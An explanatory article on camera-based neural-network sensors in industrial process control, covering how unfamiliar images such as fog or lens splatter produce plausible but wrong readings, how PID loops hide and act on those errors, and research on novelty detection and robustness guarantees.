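# Detecting unfamiliar camera images that corrupt vision-based measurements in process control

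## Cameras as measuring instruments in a control loop

Process control keeps an industrial process at chosen conditions automatically, by measuring quantities such as temperature, pressure and level and correcting the process when they drift. Most of the instruments it uses, such as thermocouples, pressure transmitters and flow meters, measure one quantity each. Some plants also use, or plan to use, a *vision sensor*, which is a camera plus a trained neural network that turns each image into a number, the sensor's *reading*, that a controller can use. A splattered lens, fog, a shifted camera or a new material can make the reading wrong but still plausible. Novelty detection is the search for images unlike those the network was trained on. *SAFE-OCC* (Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues, 2022) presents a form of it designed for vision sensors in process control.

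### The feedback loop

A polymer extruder shows how a control loop works. Molten plastic flows into a vessel, where a rotating screw carries it onward. If the level of the melt strays too far, the equipment trips (shuts itself down). Operators therefore choose a *setpoint*, the level the controller tries to maintain, such as 75% of the vessel's capacity. A sensor measures the level, and the controller subtracts this reading from the setpoint to get the error. The controller then uses the error to adjust an actuator, here a valve on the polymer feed. The level changes in response, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

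The commonest controller computes its correction from three terms, proportional, integral and derivative, hence the name PID:

$$z(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here e(t) is the error at time t, z(t) is how far the controller moves the valve from its resting position, and the three K's are gains that an engineer tunes.

The proportional term adjusts the valve in proportion to the present error, but on its own it usually leaves the level short of the setpoint. Suppose the valve is 40% open when the error is zero, but a 50% opening is needed to replace the polymer the screw carries away. With a proportional gain of 2, the controller supplies the missing 10 points only while the error is 5 points, so the level settles at 70% instead of the 75% setpoint. The integral term removes that gap by adding up the error over time. The sum grows while the level is below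 the setpoint, opening the valve further until the level reaches 75%, and then holds the valve at 50%. The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes. When the level climbs quickly towards the setpoint, the error shrinks, so the term turns negative and the valve starts to close early enough to limit the overshoot. This term is sensitive to jitter, since a reading that jumps from one image to the next looks like a very fast change.

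All three terms start from the error, and the error contains the reading. The true level appears nowhere in the formula.

### Why operators watch some quantities on video

Extruders have level instruments that work by differential pressure, steam pressure or nuclear radiation. According to *Systems and methods of monitoring and controlling an industrial process* (2022), an ExxonMobil patent, these are sometimes too unreliable for automatic control, especially during startup and shutdown. Plants therefore point a camera into the vessel and display the image on a screen. If the level looks abnormal, an operator uses an override switch and controls the feed by hand until the level looks normal again. The patent uses "non-sensible" for quantities like this, which ordinary instruments measure poorly or cannot measure at all.

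The other main example is the flare, a stack that burns off waste gas. An experienced operator can judge from the smoke how well a flare is burning. Dark or heavy smoke suggests too little air, so the operator injects steam, whose turbulence mixes more air into the flame. When there is hardly any smoke, the operator may be able to cut the steam and save money.

Pulsipher and colleagues treat the operator watching the screen as part of the control loop. The operator either changes the setpoint or adds a manual action on top of the controller's, much as a driver adjusts cruise control after seeing the road ahead. This work is tiring because one operator usually has many systems to watch. Still, *Prototype Study for Monitoring Flare Performance* (2018) reported that operators often neglect the flare automation they already have because controlling the flare by eye is just as easy.

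A network that replaces the operator outputs a number for every image, which the controller can use directly. In the ExxonMobil patent, trained operators label the extruder's training data by watching recorded video and assigning a level to each frame or group of frames. In one sample of about five minutes, their labels range from 60% to 100%. Training then adjusts the network until its output is close to the labels. Because the network learns to imitate a skilled person's estimate, its output can match the labels closely and still be wrong about the melt. Where a laboratory can measure the quantity, such as the viscosity of a polymer sample, engineers can use the laboratory's values as labels instead.

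A person who sees fog on the lens knows that the picture is bad and stops judging the level from it. The plant loses this check when a network takes over, unless engineers build one in. The patent allows the ordinary level instruments to stay in service alongside the camera, so that each can check the other or take over when the other fails.

### From image to number

This work usually uses a convolutional neural network, in which some layers extract features from the image and others turn those features into a number.

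A computer stores a grey image as a grid of brightness values and a colour image as three such grids. The first part of the network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. In an operation called convolution, it multiplies the filter's weights by the brightness values underneath at each position and adds up the products. For example, a filter of three rows and three columns might have 1s in the top row, 0s in the middle and −1s at the bottom. If bright vessel wall (brightness 0.9) lies under the top row and dark polymer (0.1) under the bottom row, the result is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. On plain wall, the result is 0. This filter therefore responds to horizontal edges, such as the surface of the melt, and its results across the image map those edges.

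Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody has to design them. After each convolution, the network applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero, and then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small block. The network repeats this sequence several times. The early rounds pick out edges and colours, and the later ones use that output to respond to larger and more complicated shapes, as Pulsipher and colleagues illustrate with VGG16, a well-known image network. The numbers these inner layers compute are called *features*.

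The second part takes the list of features, often thousands of them, and passes it through a few layers of weighted sums until one number is left: 75%, for instance. Training tunes both parts together. If y is the label on training image k, ŷ is the network's output for that image, and θ stands for all the weights, the usual aim for a numerical reading is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{k} \left(\hat{y}_k - y_k\right)^2$$

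Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the trained filters as extracting the information that best explains the output of interest. Training keeps whatever features helped predict the labels on the training images, whether those features come from the polymer, the vessel or the lens.

A flare-smoke model in JPT's *Deep-Learning-Based Flare-Smoke Detection Allows Real-Time Application* uses a vision transformer, a newer type of network, to mark the smoky region pixel by pixel, which gives the smoke's area and density.

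### Where vision sensors are in use

How much a wrong reading matters depends on what the reading is connected to, which varies considerably among the published examples. In the ExxonMobil patent, the reading drives an actuator for both the extruder and the flare. The patent describes this use but reports no results from a plant, and its numerical test used pictures of a pendulum.

For flares, there is evidence of real use. AFPM's *Driving Sustainability Through Application of Deep-Learning-Based Flare Smoke Detection, Alerting and Control*, a conference abstract from ExxonMobil's engineering company, describes a system that detects smoke in the feed from existing security cameras, alerts staff and connects to the distributed control system, the networked computers that run a plant. The abstract refers to the application as implemented in the plant but does not specify how much of the control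 runs without an operator's consent. Another patent, *Smoke auto-detection and control for industrial flares*, describes software that rates smoke from 0 to 10 and sends the rating to the control system, where it can trigger an alarm and either automatic or manual action, as the plant chooses.

Waste incinerators may be further along in using cameras for control. Waste varies from load to load, so the fire fluctuates, and skilled operators constantly watch images from inside the furnace. Kanadevia, the Japanese plant builder formerly called Hitachi Zosen, says its system uses combustion images to predict the state of the fire several minutes ahead and adjusts operating parameters in place of the operators. Iqony's product page, *AI-based fire power control makes waste incineration more efficient*, describes a video camera and a thermal camera that point towards the end of the combustion zone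 and supply furnace temperatures for firing control. Both companies are describing their own products, so their accounts are decent evidence that such loops exist but weak evidence of how well they cope with a dirty lens. University of Bremen's *Optimized control of waste incineration plants* describes a research project at a waste plant in the port of Bremen that aims to feed predictions from camera images into an ordinary firing-rate controller.

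Two Russian installations from 2026 send camera output to a person instead of directly to the process controls. The steelworks EVRAZ NTMK has put cameras on the nozzles that blow hot air and coal dust into two of its blast furnaces, according to URBC's *ЕВРАЗ НТМК внедрил систему видеоаналитики для контроля работы доменных печей* (2026). In early November the operator was already receiving the video, but the analysis software was still in its final stage of development. That software will notify staff of deviations, and loss of the image is one of the things it will check for. The aluminium producer Rusal uses a network at its Krasnoyarsk smelter to detect smoke or fire escaping from the electrolysis cells and call an operator, and it is installing the system at four more plants, according to Ferra.ru's *«Русал» установит системы машинного зрения на пяти заводах*. The developers trained the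 network to distinguish real smoke and fire from flashing vehicle lights and reflected sun.

Closed loops are easier to study in simulation. Pastillation turns a melt into small solid drops, or pastilles, by pressing it through a perforated rotating shell onto a cooled steel belt. The nozzles clog at random, so operators watch the belt and adjust its speed or the inlet pressure to compensate. In *A Digital Twin Simulator of a Pastillation Process*, González, Pulsipher and colleagues (2025) simulated this process with clogging patterns taken from images of an industrial line. They trained a network to estimate the pastilles' temperature and flow rate from simulated thermal images of the belt, and a PID controller used the temperature estimate to set the belt speed. They limited how much the speed could change in one step to protect the machinery. The loop, which was tested only in simulation,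 reached each of three setpoints (82, 86 and 90°F) within 150 time steps, although the temperature estimate was off by about 5°F early in the hottest run.

In *Phase-Interface Instance Segmentation as a Visual Sensor for Laboratory Process Monitoring*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to outline real laboratory glassware and the boundaries between liquids, solids and gas inside it. In a separating funnel, the software tracked the distance between the liquid's surface and the boundary between its two layers. Separation was complete when that distance stopped changing, and the timing matched human judgement well. The system displays and records its results for people to use, but does not control an actuator. Li and colleagues also cite HeinSight 2.0, an earlier laboratory system that does both monitoring and control.

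In 2022, Jiang and colleagues described vision-based feedback control as being in its infancy. Applications to flares and incinerators suggest that it has since moved beyond that stage, or had already begun to. The research on what happens when such a control loop receives an unfamiliar image comes from a much smaller group of people. Pulsipher is an inventor on the ExxonMobil patent and co-wrote SAFE-OCC, the pastillation study and Jiang's chapter.

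### How ordinary instruments report their own faults

Plants have a convention for reporting broken sensors. An ordinary instrument's transmitter, the electronics that pass its measurement to the control system, commonly sends the measurement as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). The bottom of the measuring range is 4 mA and the top is 20 mA, so a level of 75% is sent as 4 + 0.75 × 16 = 16 mA. A current outside the 4 to 20 mA band means that the device has failed.

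NAMUR, an international association of automation users in the process industries, standardised this fault signal in its recommendation NE 43. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the signal alerts the control system early enough to limit the fault's effects. A Texas Instruments data sheet for transmitter chips (2023) gives the NE 43 fault levels as below 3.6 mA and above 21 mA. A Yokogawa pressure transmitter outputs 21.6 mA when its processor or hardware fails, or 3.2 mA if set to signal low.

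Optical instruments can also signal a fault through their output current. Vaisala's *Default mA output value* describes an instrument that measures concentration through a prism. The user can choose a fault current, such as 3 or 22 mA, which the instrument outputs when it detects no optical image, no sample or a coating on the prism. The designers anticipated the coated prism, which is much the same problem as a splattered camera lens.

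The convention covers only the faults a transmitter can detect. The extruder's level instruments, for example, can be wrong during startup while their current stays well inside the normal band. A vision sensor can likewise raise an alarm when the camera loses power or stops sending frames. But if the camera works and the lens is dirty, the network still receives a grid of brightness values, and its arithmetic always returns a number. The ExxonMobil patent proposes separate confidence checks for this reason. Without them, a sensor with a splattered lens might read a vessel that is 90% full as 60% full. The controller would then receive 13.6 mA, the same current it would receive if the lens were clean and the vessel were 60% full.

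## Why a learned sensor misreads images unlike its training data

Training fits a vision sensor's output to the true value only for images like those in its training set. The sensor's reading of a *novel image*, one unlike those in the training set, can be very wrong. The usual cause is a *disturbance*, which is anything other than the measured quantity that changes the image, such as fog, splatter or a blocked view.

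### What training leaves open

Training minimises the sum of squared errors on the training images only. The network still interpolates well on most new images, because an ordinary new image resembles many training images and the network's output usually changes little between similar images. On images further from the training set, the network extrapolates, and the training error is the same whether its output there is right or wrong.

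A toy level sensor with a single feature shows the problem. Let the feature x be the horizontal-edge filter's response at the surface of the melt, and suppose this edge looks sharper in a fuller vessel because the surface is nearer the lamp. In the training images, x lies between 2 and 3. Here are two possible sensors:

$$f(x) = 25x + 15 \qquad\qquad g(x) = 25x + 15 + 50\,\max(0,\; 2 - x)$$

Since x never drops below 2 in training, the last term of g is zero on every training image. Both sensors therefore fit the labels equally well, and the training data give no reason to prefer either. On a clear image with x = 2.4, both read 75%. If fog halves the contrast between wall and polymer, x falls to 1.2. The vessel is still 75% full, but f reads 45% and g reads 85%.

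A real network has many more features, and a disturbance can create false ones as well as weaken true ones. For example, the lower edge of a pale smear of splatter in front of dark polymer is bright above and dark below, like the melt's surface. If the later layers respond to that edge as they would to the surface, the reading moves towards the height of the smear, and a vessel that is 90% full can read as 60%. The last layers turn any features into a number, and no number is reserved for marking an image as unreadable.

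When a learned sensor misreads an unfamiliar image, the wrong number is often believable. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks' outputs often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best prediction possible without the input, which is the average training label for a network trained on squared error. The drift appeared across eight datasets, including two in which the network estimated a number from an image.

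To find the cause, Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. The more they altered the images, the weaker the signal from the features became in the later layers. Each layer also adds fixed numbers, called biases, that do not depend on the image. As the signal weakens, the biases dominate the output. In a trained network, the biases alone give roughly the best constant guess, meaning the single answer that would minimize error if the network ignored the image, so the output drifts toward that answer. If an extruder's training video mostly shows levels near the setpoint, this drift would produce a reading near the setpoint. Some images are exceptions, including those deliberately altered to fool a network, and the researchers cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

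### Errors in the pendulum experiment

Pulsipher and colleagues measured these errors in a simulation, where the true state is always known. They ran a standard simulation of a motor-driven pendulum 200 times with random motor commands and collected 7,750 images. They used 70% of the images to train a network to output the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle from upright, which avoids the jump from 359° to 0°.

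Image-editing software was then used to add six disturbances: random blockages, out-of-focus blur, fog, random noise, a shift in the camera's direction and splatter on the lens. Sensor A was trained only on clean images. Sensors B to G had the same design, but each was trained on clean images and images with one disturbance. The table gives the average distance between each sensor's pair of numbers and the true pair. Bold figures mark the image types the sensor was trained on.

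| Sensor | Added in training | Clean | Blockages | Blur | Fog | Noise | Shift | Splatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | **0.024** | 1.092 | 0.165 | 1.141 | 0.598 | 0.750 | 0.890 |
| B | blockages | **0.060** | **0.293** | 0.197 | 0.620 | 0.148 | 0.958 | 0.903 |
| C | blur | **0.023** | 1.507 | **0.021** | 1.493 | 0.540 | 0.760 | 1.047 |
| D | fog | **0.029** | 1.094 | 0.143 | **0.066** | 0.382 | 0.972 | 0.576 |
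| E | noise | **0.028** | 1.383 | 0.161 | 1.022 | **0.031** | 0.774 | 0.860 |
| F | shift | **0.046** | 1.209 | 0.138 | 1.483 | 0.707 | **0.199** | 0.703 |
| G | splatter | **0.019** | 1.296 | 0.069 | 0.975 | 0.155 | 0.660 | **0.055** |

These distances are easier to judge as angles. The true pair always lies on a circle of radius 1. If the output also lies on that circle, a distance d corresponds to an angle of 2 arcsin(d/2), and sensor A is off by about 1.4° on clean images, 9° with blur, 35° with noise, 66° with blockages and 70° in fog. The conversion is rough because the output need not lie on the circle and each figure is an average over many images. The ExxonMobil patent also prints the same seven figures for a pendulum sensor, but labels them mean squared error rather than distances. If that label is right, the typical clean error would be nearer 9°, and the error with blockages about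 63°.

The largest errors are greater than those of a sensor that ignores the image. Always outputting the average training label would give an error of no more than about 1, provided the test images show a similar mix of angles, and guessing a random point on the circle would give about 1.27. Sensor A exceeds 1 with blockages and in fog, and sensor C reaches about 1.5 on both. These errors are too large for outputs that simply drifted back to the average, so the outputs must often have pointed in a definite wrong direction or landed well outside the circle.

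The averages also don't show how widely the errors vary. When Pulsipher and colleagues plotted sensor G's errors image by image, those for blocked images were scattered much more widely than those for clean or splattered ones. The researchers interpret this as the sensor making uninformed guesses, some of which happen to be close.

### Adding disturbed images to the training set

One remedy is to train the sensor on disturbed images. Engineers can easily create these by using software to add fog or splatter to existing images, a technique called image augmentation. The labels stay the same, since a vessel that is 75% full is still 75% full behind fog.

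Training a sensor on images with a disturbance greatly reduces its error under that disturbance. Sensor D, which was trained with fog, has an error of 0.066 (about 4°) in fog, compared with 1.141 for sensor A. Training with splatter cuts the splatter error from 0.890 to 0.055, and training with noise cuts the noise error from 0.598 to 0.031.

The protection carries over unevenly to other disturbances. Sensor D's error with blockages is 1.094, practically the same as sensor A's. Training with blockages or splatter cuts the noise error to about a quarter of sensor A's, but training with blur raises the fog error from 1.141 to 1.493. Sensors B to G were each tested on five disturbances missing from their training, and in 15 of these 30 pairings the error was higher than sensor A's. Pulsipher and colleagues trained only one network for each mixture of images, so the small differences may be due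 to chance. Even so, the table gives no evidence that training with one disturbance protects a sensor against disturbances in general.

The experiment did not include a single sensor trained on all six disturbances. Such training would probably reduce the errors on all six, but the sensor would still be vulnerable to disturbances nobody anticipated. According to the ExxonMobil patent, some unusual images are so rare that a plant may never capture enough of them to train on.

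### Why training cannot restore a blocked view

Sensor B was trained on images with blockages, but its error on blocked images is still 0.293, or about 17°. Pulsipher and colleagues attribute this to blockages that cover the pendulum completely. Those images look the same whatever the pendulum's angle, so no amount of training can teach the sensor to recover the angle from them.

The squared error of any sensor splits into two parts. Let V be the image, y the true value, ŷ(V) the reading and 𝔼 an average over many images:

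$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}(V)-y)^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y}(V)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid V])^2\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid V)\big]$$

The first part measures how far the reading is from the best possible estimate for that image, which is the average of all the true values consistent with the image. Better training can reduce this part to zero. The second part is the spread of those true values, which does not depend on the network.

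Suppose splatter hides the part of the extruder's vessel between 60% and 90%, and the surface of the melt is somewhere behind it, with every level equally likely. A perfectly trained sensor would report the best estimate, 75%, every time, though the true level may be up to 15 points higher or lower. Because 75% is also the setpoint, the controller would make no correction. The missing information has to come from another source, such as a clean lens, a second camera, earlier images or the ordinary level instruments.

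A shifted camera may cause a milder form of the same ambiguity, since a tilted view of an upright pendulum can resemble a straight view of a leaning one. This could be why sensor F still has an error of 0.199 on shifted images after training on them.

Pulsipher and colleagues recommend leaving completely obscured images out of the training set. The network cannot learn anything about the pendulum from such images, and a novelty detector trained on the same set learns to accept them as normal.

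### Camera, surroundings and process

The ExxonMobil patent lists many kinds of image that could cause a sensor to give a wrong measurement. The cause may lie in the camera, its surroundings or the process itself, and this largely determines what engineers can do about it.

Camera problems include splatter on the lens, a change of focus, a knock that moves the camera, missing video frames and errors when software resizes the picture. These problems can occur even when the process is running normally. Software can simulate most of them for training, and a technician can often remove the cause by cleaning or realigning the camera.

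The surroundings can also alter the image, through rain, snow, fog, changes in lighting and objects that pass in front of the camera. Many of these come and go without anyone touching the equipment. Software can imitate them too, but less faithfully, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and a real lamp casts shadows that depend on the shape of the vessel.

Novelty from the process is harder to deal with. In the patent's example, a sensor trained on images of opaque polymer receives images of transparent polymer. The bright wall now shows through the melt. If the wall's brightness is 0.9 above the surface and 0.8 through the polymer, the horizontal-edge filter returns 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.3 instead of the 2.4 it gives for dark polymer. Cleaning the camera doesn't help, because the lens is already clean and the picture is sharp. Engineers also can't easily produce the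 new images by editing the old ones. The patent's solution is to retrain the network on images of the transparent polymer, which engineers must first collect and label.

The process can also produce unfamiliar images by moving outside its usual range. This may explain the 5°F error early in the hottest run of the pastillation simulation, when the pastilles were still very hot. González and colleagues report a typical error of only about 1.25°F on test images. Dirt, fog or camera movement could not have caused the larger error, because the same simulator had produced the training images. The researchers suggest that the training set may have held too few images of high temperatures. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by adding hot images and retraining. If so, the images were unfamiliar because of the temperature the sensor was measuring, which was furthest from normal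 when the controller had most to correct.

A Princeton study gives some idea of which changes do most harm. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested nine large models that estimate the distance to every point in a single picture. They used computer-generated scenes so they could change one thing at a time. They scored each model on how much its error on a chosen object varied between versions of a scene, so a higher score means a less stable model. The average score across the nine models was 0.18 for changes in lighting, 0.31 for a new material on the object and 0.35 for a partly hidden object. It was 0.42 for rolling the camera about its axis and 0.55 for changing the focal length while moving the camera to keep the object the same size in the picture.

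The models were therefore steadier under new lighting than under a new camera position or lens setting. This ranking may not hold in a plant, because estimating distance in a furnished room is a different task from measuring a melt. Still, it is a reason to take a loose camera bracket at least as seriously as a change in lighting.

### How current vision models cope

The pendulum sensors were small networks trained on a few thousand simulated pictures of one object. By 2026, engineers could start from a much larger network already trained on a huge variety of images. Such networks still lose accuracy as images become less like their training data, but more gradually.

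*Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) presents a model, built on the large pretrained image network DINOv3, that estimates the direction each visible surface faces. Its average error was 13.6° on clean photographs, 15.2° in light fog, 19.6° in the heaviest fog and 33.4° under the heaviest random noise. Across 15 kinds of corruption at full strength, the error averaged 21.5°.

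The study also compared this system with a simpler one built on the same pretrained network. The simpler system's error was 4° higher on clean images (17.6°) but only 1° higher under full-strength corruption (an average of 22.5°). A plant that chooses a sensor by its accuracy on clean images may therefore gain little when the lens is dirty.

Distance estimates lose a similar amount of accuracy. In *OpenDepth*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted an image-editing model to estimate distance and trained it on pictures with added darkness, fog, snow and blur. Its average error was 6.3% of the true distance on ordinary street scenes and between 11.7% and 14.1% on scenes with darkness, snow, motion blur or noise. The error of Depth Anything V2, a widely used model, rose from 8.3% to between 11.5% and 15.7%. Strong disturbances in these two studies often raised the error to between 1.5 and 2.5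 times its value on clean images, whereas fog in the pendulum experiment raised sensor A's error nearly fiftyfold.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of the disturbed training images alone. Adding them cut the error on one set of real night-time street scenes from 18.0% to 16.6%. The researchers then trained the network to also compute nearly the same features from a disturbed picture as from its clean original, which cut the error to 14.8%. This second step acts directly on the features, where the misreading begins, and it helped more than the extra images alone. But it needs a clean and a disturbed version of the same scene, so it works only for disturbances that someone can simulate.

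General-purpose chatbots that accept video are another candidate for reading instruments, though the evidence on them is older and concerns movement rather than disturbances. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on clear, steadily lit videos of moving gauges. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking met the accuracy standard, and only on one of the three gauges. Several models returned a constant value while the pointer moved, an error that would look like a stable process on a control-room screen. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

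The distance figures probably overstate the models' accuracy as measuring instruments. Before scoring each picture, Zhang and colleagues rescaled and shifted the model's estimates to fit the true distances as closely as possible, which is standard practice in that field. This removes any error that affects the whole picture equally. A plant has no true values to fit against, so such an error would remain in the reading.

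## How a control loop hides and acts on a wrong reading

A controller adjusts the process until the reading matches the setpoint. If the reading is wrong, the controller moves the process to the wrong state, and the display then looks normal.

A *corrupted reading* is one whose error is larger than the control task can tolerate, or |ŷ − y| > τ, where y is the true value, ŷ is the reading and τ is the tolerance. The tolerance depends on the process. For example, an extruder that trips at 80% can tolerate a 5-point error at a setpoint of 60%, but not at 78%.

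A corrupted reading is *silent* if it passes every check the control system makes on the number and no fault signal comes with it. Whether a reading is silent therefore depends partly on the plant. Almost any control system can reject a level of 130%, but a reading of 45% is plausible even when the vessel is 75% full. Pulsipher and colleagues designed SAFE-OCC because of the danger that such readings will reach a controller undetected.

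### A constant error

Suppose the sensor's error is a constant bias b, so that ŷ = y + b. Because of the integral term, the valve can come to rest only when the controller's error e is zero:

$$e = y_{sp} - (y + b) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = y_{sp} - b$$

where y_sp is the setpoint. The reading ends up at the setpoint and the true value misses it by the whole bias.

A simple model of the extruder shows how this develops over time. The level setpoint is 60%, and the equipment trips at 80%. A valve opening of 50% replaces exactly what the screw carries away, and each extra point of opening raises the level by 0.025 points per second. The controller has a proportional gain of 2, an integral gain of 0.02 and, for now, no derivative term.

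Splatter then makes the sensor read 10 points low, so the reading drops from 60% to 50% and the controller opens the valve to 70%. The level starts to climb at 0.5 points per second. The reading returns to 60% after 43 seconds and overshoots by about a point before settling there, with the true level at 70%.

On the operator's screen, this looks like a controller correcting a real fall in the level. If the sensor had not been connected to a controller, the reading would have stayed at 50%, and an operator might have gone to look.

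An operator can't detect the error from the valve position either, because the screw removes polymer at the same rate whatever the level, so the valve returns to 50%. In a tank that drains by gravity, the outflow grows with the square root of the level, so holding the level at 70% instead of 60% takes about 8% more feed. An operator who knows the usual valve position might notice that difference.

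Alarms that use the same reading are off by the same amount. If the reading were 10 percentage points too low, a high-level alarm set at 75% would sound only when the true level reached 85%, after the equipment had tripped.

### Readings that freeze, jump or drift

A reading can also freeze, for instance when the video stops updating or the network returns the same number for every obscured image. Suppose it sticks at 50% while the true level is 60%. The valve opens to 70% at once, and the integral term then opens it by another 0.2 points per second. Moving the valve can't change the reading, so this continues until the valve is fully open, which would take 150 seconds. The true level passes the trip point after about 34 seconds. A quiz for control engineers from ISA, an automation society, calls this runaway *integral windup*. A reading stuck above the setpoint closes the valve instead,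 and the vessel runs empty.

Windup also outlasts the fault. If the lens clears after 20 seconds, the integral term still holds the valve 4 points wider than before. This extra opening goes away only after the reading has spent some time above the setpoint. An attentive operator can at least see this pattern, since the reading stays away from the setpoint while the valve keeps moving.

A reading that freezes exactly at the setpoint is harder to notice, because the only clue on the screen is a line that is flatter than usual. The error is zero, so the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the integral term stays constant. The valve stops moving, and the level is no longer controlled even though the controller is still running. If the feed pressure then rises slightly, so that the same valve opening delivers the flow that 52% used to, the level climbs by 0.05 points per second and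 reaches the trip point in less than seven minutes. This case is plausible because networks' outputs often drift towards the average training label.

Erratic readings are easier to see, but they are hard on the machinery. Suppose the camera takes ten images per second and the reading jumps by 2 points from one image to the next. The apparent rate of change is 20 points per second, so with a derivative gain of 1, the derivative term moves the valve by 20 points, compared with 4 points from the proportional term. Doubling the frame rate doubles the derivative term's response to the same jump. LTH's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2019), a set of lecture slides from Lund, lists feeding measurement noise into the system as one of the two bad properties of feedback, alongside instability.

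The melt level hardly moves during these swings because each lasts only a tenth of a second. It does move if the readings scatter around the wrong value. For example, guesses centred on 50% regardless of the true level act, on average, like a reading frozen at 50%.

Slow drift is probably the hardest error to notice. If a film builds up on the lens and lowers the reading by 1 point per hour, the controller corrects each tiny change with about 0.01 points of extra valve opening. The reading never visibly leaves 60%, so a check for sudden jumps cannot catch the error, even though the true level reaches 70% after ten hours.

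Ordinary sensors have the same problem. PharmTech (2006), a pharmaceutical trade magazine, gives the example of a humidity chamber whose sensor should send 5 volts at 50% humidity but drifts until it sends 5 volts at 48%. The controller keeps the signal at 5 volts, the display keeps showing 50%, and the alarms at 4.5 and 5.5 volts never sound, however far the sensor drifts.

### The time budget

The time available to stop a corrupted reading from causing a trip is roughly

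$$T = \frac{M}{v}$$

where M is the safety margin, the distance between the true value and the point where damage or a trip occurs, and v is the speed at which the true value is moving towards it. With a margin of 10 points and a speed of 0.5 points per second, the plant has 20 seconds. Detection delay, the switch to another form of control and the valve's own travel time must all fit into that.

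Both quantities depend on the true value, which nobody can see. In the bias example, the true level has settled at 70%, 10 points below the trip. If the reading freezes 10 points below the setpoint, the level starts rising at 0.5 points per second and reaches the trip in about 20 seconds. An operator who trusts the display, which shows 50%, would expect it to take 60 seconds.

The level also rises faster over time because the integral term keeps opening the valve, which shortens the 20 seconds to about 18. With the valve fully open, the level rises by 1.25 points per second and uses up a 10-point margin in 8 seconds. An engineer who doesn't know how the sensor will fail should probably plan for 8 seconds.

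Restricting the valve's range makes the margin last longer, but it also weakens the controller's response to real changes in the process. If the controller may only move the valve between 40% and 60%, the level cannot rise faster than 0.25 points per second, and the same margin lasts 40 seconds.

A constant bias may not use up the margin, because the level stops rising once its increase offsets the bias, whereas with a frozen reading it keeps rising. In the model, the level under a constant bias peaks at about 71%.

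### What control theory can guarantee

Control theorists have asked when a loop that relies on a learned sensor is provably safe. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, gave what they believed was the first guarantee for a vision-based loop that extends beyond the training data. Their proof rests on these assumptions:

- Engineers know the equations of the process, and the equations are linear.
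- The state of the process alone determines the image, so the same level always produces the same picture.
- The reading's error is at most R at the training states.
- Within some radius of each training state, the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from that state.

Let ε be the largest reading error during operation and δ the furthest the process gets from its training states. Then

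$$\varepsilon \le R + S\,\delta \qquad\qquad \delta \le D + G\,\varepsilon$$

Here D is how far the process would stray with perfect readings, and G is how strongly the loop converts reading errors into movement of the process. The two inequalities feed each other. A reading error pushes the process away from familiar states, where the readings get worse, which pushes it further. Substituting the second into the first gives

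$$\varepsilon \le \frac{R + S D}{1 - S G}$$

provided that SG is below 1 and δ stays within the radius. (The December 2019 version prints D without the factor S, apparently a slip.)

In the extruder model, G is at least 1, because a constant bias shifts the level by the full amount of the bias. Overshoot raises G to about 1.23 for the worst pattern of errors. If R is 1 point, S is 0.2 and D is 3 points, the reading error stays below about 2.1 points, and the level stays within 5.6 points of the training states.

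An engineer can lower G by making the controller less sensitive to its readings, though it then follows a moving setpoint less closely. Dean and colleagues also showed that some loops need this lower sensitivity. For these loops, they could construct a reading error that makes the process unstable as soon as G reaches 1/S.

Tests of the idea used simulated images of a moving white circle and dashboard views from CARLA, a driving simulator. Controllers designed with the limit on G kept the system close to the training data, while standard controllers drove it away from that data until perception and control failed together. A control loop can therefore cause unfamiliar images itself, even when the lens is clean.

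Fog violates the assumption about images on which the guarantee depends. The proof uses the distance between states, not between images. If a vessel is 60% full behind a splattered lens and the training data include that state, the distance to the nearest training state is zero. The formula therefore bounds the error at 1 point, but the actual error is 10 points. If the splatter is counted as part of the state, the state may lie outside every radius, in which case the theorem gives no bound.

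A footnote by Dean and colleagues extends many of the results to image noise, as long as the sensor's response to that noise has a known limit. They say many vision algorithms tolerate disturbances such as random pixel noise and small blocked areas. The pendulum sensor trained only on clean images handled both poorly, so engineers should check each network's tolerance. If the limit is 30 points, adding it to R gives a bound of about 42 points, which is too large to be useful for controlling a level.

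Yun and Azizan (2025) make the same objection in *ATOM-CBF* to a later method that assumes a fixed bound on the reading error. The method is a safety filter, a program that changes a robot's commands when they would bring it too close to danger, and it adds a buffer to allow for the assumed error. Yun and Azizan point out that the true error can far exceed the assumed one on novel inputs.

In one simulation, a four-legged robot used a network that had learned to locate a sphere in high-contrast scenes. With a plain safety filter, the robot hit the obstacle in 2% of runs. When the scene was washed out as if by dense fog and a cube replaced the sphere, it hit the obstacle in 97% of 100 runs. The plain filter had no buffer, so the experiment did not measure how well a fixed buffer would have worked.

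Their own filter widens the buffer when a separate score indicates that the input is unfamiliar, and it had no collisions. This is good evidence that the idea can work, but not a new guarantee. In a companion test with a laser-guided model car, the more useful of two versions also had no collisions in 1,000 runs, although its buffer covered the actual error in distance only about 21% of the time. The other version had much wider buffers and left the car stuck in 66% of runs. Both depend on the score detecting the unfamiliar input.

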